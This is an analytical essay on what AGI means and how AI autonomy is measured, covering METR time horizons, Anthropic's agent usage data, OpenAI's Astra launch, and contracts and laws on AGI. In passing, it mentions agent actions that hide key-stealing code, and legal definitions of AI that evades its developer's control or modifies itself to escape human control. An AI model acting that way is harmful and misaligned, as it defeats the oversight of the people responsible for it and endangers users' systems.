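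Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these stops partly reflect a trained tendency, which neither the user's settings nor a capability score would show. A model with the same skills but a weaker tendency to ask would work alone for longer.

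### Risk and autonomy in a million actions

Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, scoring each from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Hiding code that steals access keys scored high on both, at 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, though Anthropic believes many of these actions were security tests.

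Highly autonomous agents often do harmless things, so an autonomy rating is a poor guide to risk unless it comes with a description of the job. This doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, since moving the chemicals would presumably be even riskier if nobody were supervising.

About 73% of the actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures probably overstate human involvement, because Claude sometimes identified a person who wasn't there. They also count actions rather than agents, so if one coding agent takes 400 actions while 20 other agents each send a single meeting reminder, the coding agent accounts for 95% of the data.

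### How long a task a model can finish

Usage data can't show what a model could do if people let it. For that, the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
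2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is one half.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a 20% chance of success on a 48-hour task and an 80% chance on a 3-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task can't be longer than about seven minutes.

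METR stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work autonomously. Agents typically finish a task several times faster than people do. But the agent gets no human help during the test, so the result does measure an ability to work alone. Because the test measures capability under full autonomy, it can't rate the two separately.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

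Two reanalyses help show which results are solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

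*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more tasks that require judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

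Real work also seems harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison counts against the extrapolations more than against METR, which already says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

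### One job, several measures

Suppose a user turns off approvals and gives an agent a programming job that would take a person ten hours. The agent works for 25 minutes, asks which of two database designs the user prefers, works for another 15 minutes and finishes. The measures give different results for this job, and changes in the agent affect them differently.

| Measure | Result | If the agent were twice as fast | If it had guessed instead of asking |
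|---|---|---|---|
| Length of turns | 25 and 15 minutes | 12.5 and 7.5 minutes | One turn of 40 minutes |
| Approvals | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| User's role | Consultant, L3 | Consultant, L3 | Approver or observer, L4 or L5 |
| Task length, in a METR-style test | Ten hours, if it can succeed without an answer | The same | Ten hours, if the guess was right |

When autonomy is measured by turn length, an agent that gets faster looks less autonomous, even though it has become more useful. For the same reason, comparing Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon with Claude Code's longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, is misleading. If the model worked ten times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person five hours in 30 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it still takes them together as a sign that people give models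 less freedom than the models can handle.

Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that general intelligence requires. But an agent looks more autonomous if it guesses instead of asking, so improving this ability could lower a system's measured autonomy, at least until the system also learned to stop asking unnecessary questions.

Whether experienced users give an agent more autonomy also depends on the measure. They more often let it work without approvals, but they also interrupt it more often.

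### Is autonomy a choice?

Morris and colleagues were right that capability doesn't determine autonomy. The agent index gives several examples of products that use similar models but have very different levels of supervision, and Claude Code users can change the level with a setting.

Calling autonomy a "choice" is a little too simple, because the customer chooses only among the settings that a developer offers, and Comet offers few ways to intervene. The behavior the model learned in training also matters. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly produce the autonomy seen in practice. People make most of these decisions, but no one person makes them all, and a user may not know what the developer has decided for her.

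A framework can rate capability and autonomy separately even if they are related, just as doctors record height and weight separately although tall people tend to be heavier. If better models make it worthwhile to supervise less, capability and autonomy should tend to rise together, as they did among Anthropic's staff.

### Does full autonomy need Exceptional AGI?

Morris and colleagues' other prediction, that full autonomy would become likely only with Exceptional AGI (their 99th-percentile level), has been less accurate. By the end of 2025, companies were already selling L5 products, and the models behind them were almost certainly not Exceptional AGIs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November 2026 on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and even these all fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

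A defender could reply that the top levels of the two scales mean different things. An L5 agent in the index may just be one that nobody can easily interrupt, while Morris and colleagues mean an assistant that behaves as people intend and knows when to consult them. They were also predicting when full autonomy would succeed, not when someone would first try it. On that reading, Comet's security problems support their prediction, and so does the fact that experienced programmers still interrupt Claude in one turn out of eleven.

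This reply supports the prediction for a general assistant that can take on almost anything, but not for agents with simple jobs, and it doesn't justify putting the threshold at the 99th percentile. A percentile compares a system with people, but whether to leave a system unsupervised depends more on how often it makes mistakes, how much harm they do and whether anyone can undo them. A program that translates better than 99% of professionals might still need a pharmacist to check its drug labels. Sending meeting reminders was among the most autonomous uses in Anthropic's data, and a system can do that well without being an expert at anything.

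## What depends on the word: declarations, contracts and calls to drop it

The people who announced AGI's arrival in 2026 didn't refer to any scale of capability or autonomy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations on September 3. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, Axios).

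Brockman put the claim in several ways. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about how people will use a word, so it could come true because models get better or because people lower their thresholds.

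In the same interview he called AGI a "blurry thing", but said he looks for a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He thinks it is a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its weights or in a scratchpad, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably dispute that.

Brockman's description does not require volition. He wants human oversight and control to last forever. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's research vice president, told reporters that the company had taken care to teach Astra to stay within its user's intentions.

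### Huang's post and the replies

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X, without qualification, that AGI had arrived. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and that the next 400,000 chips would bring Nvidia more revenue. Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to want evidence for his claim, though it doesn't make him wrong. His post gave the number of chips used to train Astra, which indicates how much effort went into the model but not what it can do.

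It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) covered the first, in March. Huang cited the popularity of AI agents then, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity isn't evidence that the agents are generally intelligent. And if the industry had already achieved AGI in March, AGI can't have first arrived with a later model in September.

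Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Investors seemed unmoved, and Roytburg (2026) tried to explain why in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

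Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI more than twenty years earlier, told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say anyone had achieved it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg was launching a platform for essays about AGI at the time. In its first essay, he and his fellow directors define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon. By that definition, a system that lacks even one of these capabilities isn't AGI. Neither the definition nor the reason they give mentions autonomy. Legg works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he isn't a neutral judge either, though he has held much the same view of AGI for years.

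Goertzel and Bach both told Musser that current systems fall short, but for different reasons. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, though faster. He presumably meant the tasks he had tried, because a machine that could do everything he can do, only faster, would be an AGI by most definitions. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would reason better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas today's models have to train on the internet. Neither man's standard requires agency, since an oracle could meet both.

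### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

Since neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, the AGI Society collected the tests that researchers had proposed and looked for Astra's results. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had tried Astra on many of the tests. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, Turing's test of humanlike conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain.

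The newer benchmarks supply more numbers. OpenAI reports these scores for Astra, among others:

- 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a command line
- 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, with tools allowed

These results can't show whether agency is what Astra lacks, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. Although the first three could suggest that Astra thinks better than it acts, it did no better on the exam, where it only has to answer questions, than at the command line. The results do show progress within a single test. On OSWorld, OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor took about 75 and scored 65.7%.

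The AGI Society also raises a question about what counts as one system. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society doesn't credit Astra with the discovery, because a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra formalized and verified it. Someone who applied OpenAI's charter might, because the charter defines AGI as "systems", in the plural, and the two models together did all the work.

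Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3, the set of unexplained games on which Astra did well, measures only one part of intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test, because of the word "general".

### Ten tasks and a bet

One of the most concrete tests on the AGI Society's list comes from a bet. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed in December 2024 on ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, write that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

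1. Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases.
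6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into symbols that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

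Tasks 7 to 9 also require the AI to work "with little or no human involvement". A system must pass eight of the ten tasks, so it has to pass at least one of these three. The bet therefore requires some autonomy, though the word doesn't appear in its terms. It doesn't require volition, since a publisher could choose the subject of the prizewinning book.

Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. That seems right about tasks 7 to 9, which very few people could do. But AI needs to do only one of those three if it does all the other tasks. The bet also covers what AI systems can do collectively, within limits, so no single system has to both write novels and do physics.

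AI developers have until the end of 2027, and the judges may then take months to decide, but some of Astra's results are already relevant. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for the fourth task. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence for the tenth, though the test Marcus and Brundage suggest requires success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### A yes that depends on supervision

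Unlike Huang, Forrester applied a written definition to Astra. In August 2025, the company had described AGI as software able to "autonomously act in pursuit of goals" in more than one domain. Such software must teach itself new skills, work with people and other machines, and make its own tools. Forrester also described four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent.

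Forrester concluded that Astra had reached the first stage. Astra wrote its own software libraries during the ARC-AGI-3 games, which counts as building tools. It learned, but only until the session ended. Collaboration was the weakest of the three, because current models don't build shared understanding over months as a colleague does.

Forrester describes a first-stage AGI as working within a specific domain and under close supervision, but its general definition calls for software that acts autonomously and across domains. A system could therefore be a "competent AGI" in Forrester's stages without meeting its definition of AGI. Forrester may mean that the definition describes where the four stages lead. In that case, Astra is the first step toward AGI, which is a much weaker claim than "AGI is here".

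### Verdicts on Astra

OpenAI's two definitions also set different standards for Brockman's claim. Constantin judged it by "generally smarter than humans", while TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* used the charter's standard of economically valuable work. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. A GDPval score would have been more relevant to the charter than a mathematics score, though its omission isn't evidence that Astra did badly.

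The table applies the main definitions to Astra. Where nobody has published a verdict, the entry is a judgment from the evidence available.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Missing evidence | Does the verdict turn on agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality | Yes, as earlier models did | None | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities | Unknown, and doubtful if notes don't count as memory | All ten scores | No |
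| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Unknown | An agreed list of tasks, results for metacognition | Only if the list includes long jobs |
| Legg: typical human cognitive tasks | No, according to Legg | A months-long search for weak points | No |
| Chollet: efficient learning | Strong evidence from games, but ARC Prize doesn't claim it is AGI | Learning where rules and goals are unclear | Only in that the player has to act |
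| OpenAI: "generally smarter than humans" | Yes, according to Brockman | Any agreed test | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | GDPval, unsupervised work in most occupations | Yes |
| Goertzel and Pennachin: self-understanding and self-control | Not shown | Any agreed test | Yes |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks of ten | Undecided | Results for most of the tasks | Partly, through tasks 7 to 9 |
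| Forrester: autonomous pursuit of goals | Yes, at the first stage | Collaboration over months | Yes |

The definitions that are clearly met either require only breadth or leave the judgment to the person making the claim. Most of the others remain unconfirmed because evidence is missing, not because of a known failure.

Early in 2026, Todd had considered four of the best-known definitions and concluded that AI met none of them, including the charter's, which he read as meaning that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Several of his reasons concerned independence. He argued that models were worse than almost anyone at managing projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and that they couldn't finish children's Pokémon games. Astra's skill at unfamiliar games has weakened the second example. The first still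 matters, because games give quick feedback, while a contractor may take days to call back.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on what AGI meant. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations, but Microsoft would have kept its access for longer if the declaration came late.

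In December 2024, news reports described a much more exact threshold, $100 billion in profit. According to Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the question is whether a system *could* generate that much. METR lists the threshold among definitions that focus on economic effects rather than capabilities. Profit depends on many things besides the system, although the word "could" makes the threshold sound like a measure of capability.

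Suppose OpenAI sells a system to 50 million customers for $2,500 a year each, and serving each one costs $500 a year. The profit is $100 billion a year. Then a rival launches an equally good system, and the price falls to $600. Profit drops to $5 billion a year, so under a definition based on profit the system would no longer be an AGI, though it can do exactly what it did before.

The threshold also doesn't measure generality or agency. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks its advertising software is an AGI. Although the threshold is a poor definition of intelligence, it may have been a reasonable contract term for the two companies, because accountants can measure profit and philosophers were unlikely to agree on a better definition before the contract expired.

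In October 2025 the companies restructured their partnership and, as PPC Land reports, agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Suppose the share was 20% and OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion a year; each year the panel waited would have cost OpenAI $10 billion. With that much at stake, the experts would have needed to settle the questions Brockman left to his readers, such as whether Astra's notes count as memory and how much unsupervised work it has to do.

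In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026) reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman seemed to confirm this in September when he said, in a report that Siegler quotes, that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

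By the time OpenAI's president said that AGI was here, the statement had no effect on what his company owed Microsoft. This doesn't show that he said it because it had no effect. But the earlier arrangement had one advantage for outsiders, because a formal claim would have been reviewed by people who hadn't made it.

### Laws that avoid the term

The Next Web notes that no regulator certifies AGI. Two of the most important laws on advanced AI don't define it either.

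The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how a company puts them on the market. This looks a lot like the approach of Morris and colleagues, since it combines generality with performance, disregards deployment and doesn't mention autonomy. The Act's separate definition of an "AI system" does mention autonomy, but requires only that a machine be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which excludes very little.

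California's SB 53 defines "frontier models" as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold developers can check without deciding whether a model is intelligent. Autonomy appears in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

A 2025 bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to defining AGI, although it uses the name "artificial superintelligence". To qualify, a system must match or exceed people across most domains, which many researchers would call AGI. The definition adds that the system can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, and that it might be able to modify itself in ways that get around human control. An oracle would fall outside this definition however capable it was.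 Excluding oracles is sensible if the aim is to stop runaway systems, but a poor choice if lawmakers also worry about a person who asks an oracle how to make a weapon.

Companies' own safety rules can matter more in practice than any of these definitions. OpenAI slowed Astra's release and restricted some of its abilities because the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Fried explains that a model at this threshold can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold combines a specific capability with a specific kind of autonomy. Whether Astra was an AGI doesn't seem to have affected the release.

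### Is intelligence ever general?

Some critics want to drop the term because they think it describes nothing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, denies that general intelligence exists. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialized, and people think it is general only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve.

A little arithmetic supports him. A panel of ten on/off switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. A rule can answer yes or no for each setting, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern that would make them shorter to state than a full list of their answers. People are good at learning a few, such as "yes if the first switch is on", but very bad at learning the rest.

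Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but people can still learn an enormous range of things, including chess and science, which evolution didn't prepare them for. This is a good answer to the claim that AGI is impossible, because most definitions don't require universality. Legg's requires what people can typically do. Goertzel also concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, yet he has spent decades working on AGI. LeCun's argument is a stronger objection to the name than to the things people have used it for.

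### Who gains from a vague goal

Hanna and Bender object to the term on political grounds. They argue that its definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people who claim to be building AGI, and that promises of AGI let companies take public money and avoid accountability. They cite a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's suggestion that people needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

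Part of their case depends on a low opinion of the technology, and that part is now less convincing. In June 2025 they described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, but systems built on such models have since operated computers and solved famous problems in mathematics. The question of who benefits doesn't depend on that opinion. It applies well to Huang's post, and it would apply even if Astra met every definition of AGI in the table. Schmidt's argument would still be bad in that case, because a machine that could design a cheaper power grid wouldn't have built it yet.

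Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with the effect on research. Their paper, *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, describes several traps. One is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers seem to share a goal because they share a word. Another they call "generality debt". A team that aims for something "general" can put off deciding what the system is for, whom it should serve and how to test it, but still has to make those decisions later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to name more specific goals, pursue a variety of them, and involve more people in choosing them.

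The oracle illustrates the first trap. One group of engineers might be building a system that answers any question, and another a system that runs a company unaided. Both could call their system AGI, but a safety measure designed for the first might be useless for the second.

An unspecific goal has sometimes been useful. Goertzel and his friends needed a shared name for their work because most of the field was working on narrow programs, and a list of specific goals might have led them back to those. Language models also turned out to be able to do many things that nobody had listed in advance. These examples support letting some researchers pursue generality, but not making AGI the main goal of the whole field, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues oppose.

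### A destination that gets vague up close

Toner thinks the term used to be helpful but no longer is. AI's abilities are very uneven, so it could meet one definition years before another. If it had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the differences between them wouldn't have mattered.

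She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term was enough to indicate a general direction, but today's systems meet some definitions and not others. Two people can now agree that AGI is two years away when one means a chatbot with better tools and the other means a system that could run civilization without humans.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a more forgiving comparison, likening AGI to the destination of a drive, which becomes vague only as the driver gets near it. Someone who leaves Boston for Chicago doesn't need a street address to choose the right highway. She needs a more exact destination once she reaches the suburbs, but it would be strange to conclude that she didn't have one before.

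Irving's comparison is an answer to critics who say that the term never meant anything, but not to Toner, who agrees that it was useful when AGI was far off. If anything, the comparison supports her advice, because a driver who has reached the suburbs should start using street names.

Todd defends keeping a threshold at the human level. He argues that an AI that can do less than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything they can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. He also worries that if people hear that AGI is already here and see little change in their lives, they may decide it was never a big deal and then ignore warnings about more capable systems.

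His argument for the line relies on agency more than his definitions do. He writes that an AGI "could act as an independent agent", which is why it would resemble a worker and not a tool. But an oracle that matched people at every cognitive task would also be past the human level, and a company that bought one would still need staff to act on its answers. The oracle's economic effects might still be enormous, but they would probably differ from those of an independent agent.

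Both Toner and Todd recommend naming the milestone one has in mind. Toner's suggestions include AI that is as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, and the full automation of AI research. The last is much more specific than AGI, but a writer using it still has to decide how much human involvement to allow. Todd's test for one version is whether progress would slow more if a lab stopped using its AI than if it fired all its human researchers. If losing the AI would cut a lab's progress by 70% and losing the researchers would cut it by 60%, the lab would pass Todd's test but still depend heavily on its researchers. It would fail a test of whether the AI could do the research alone.
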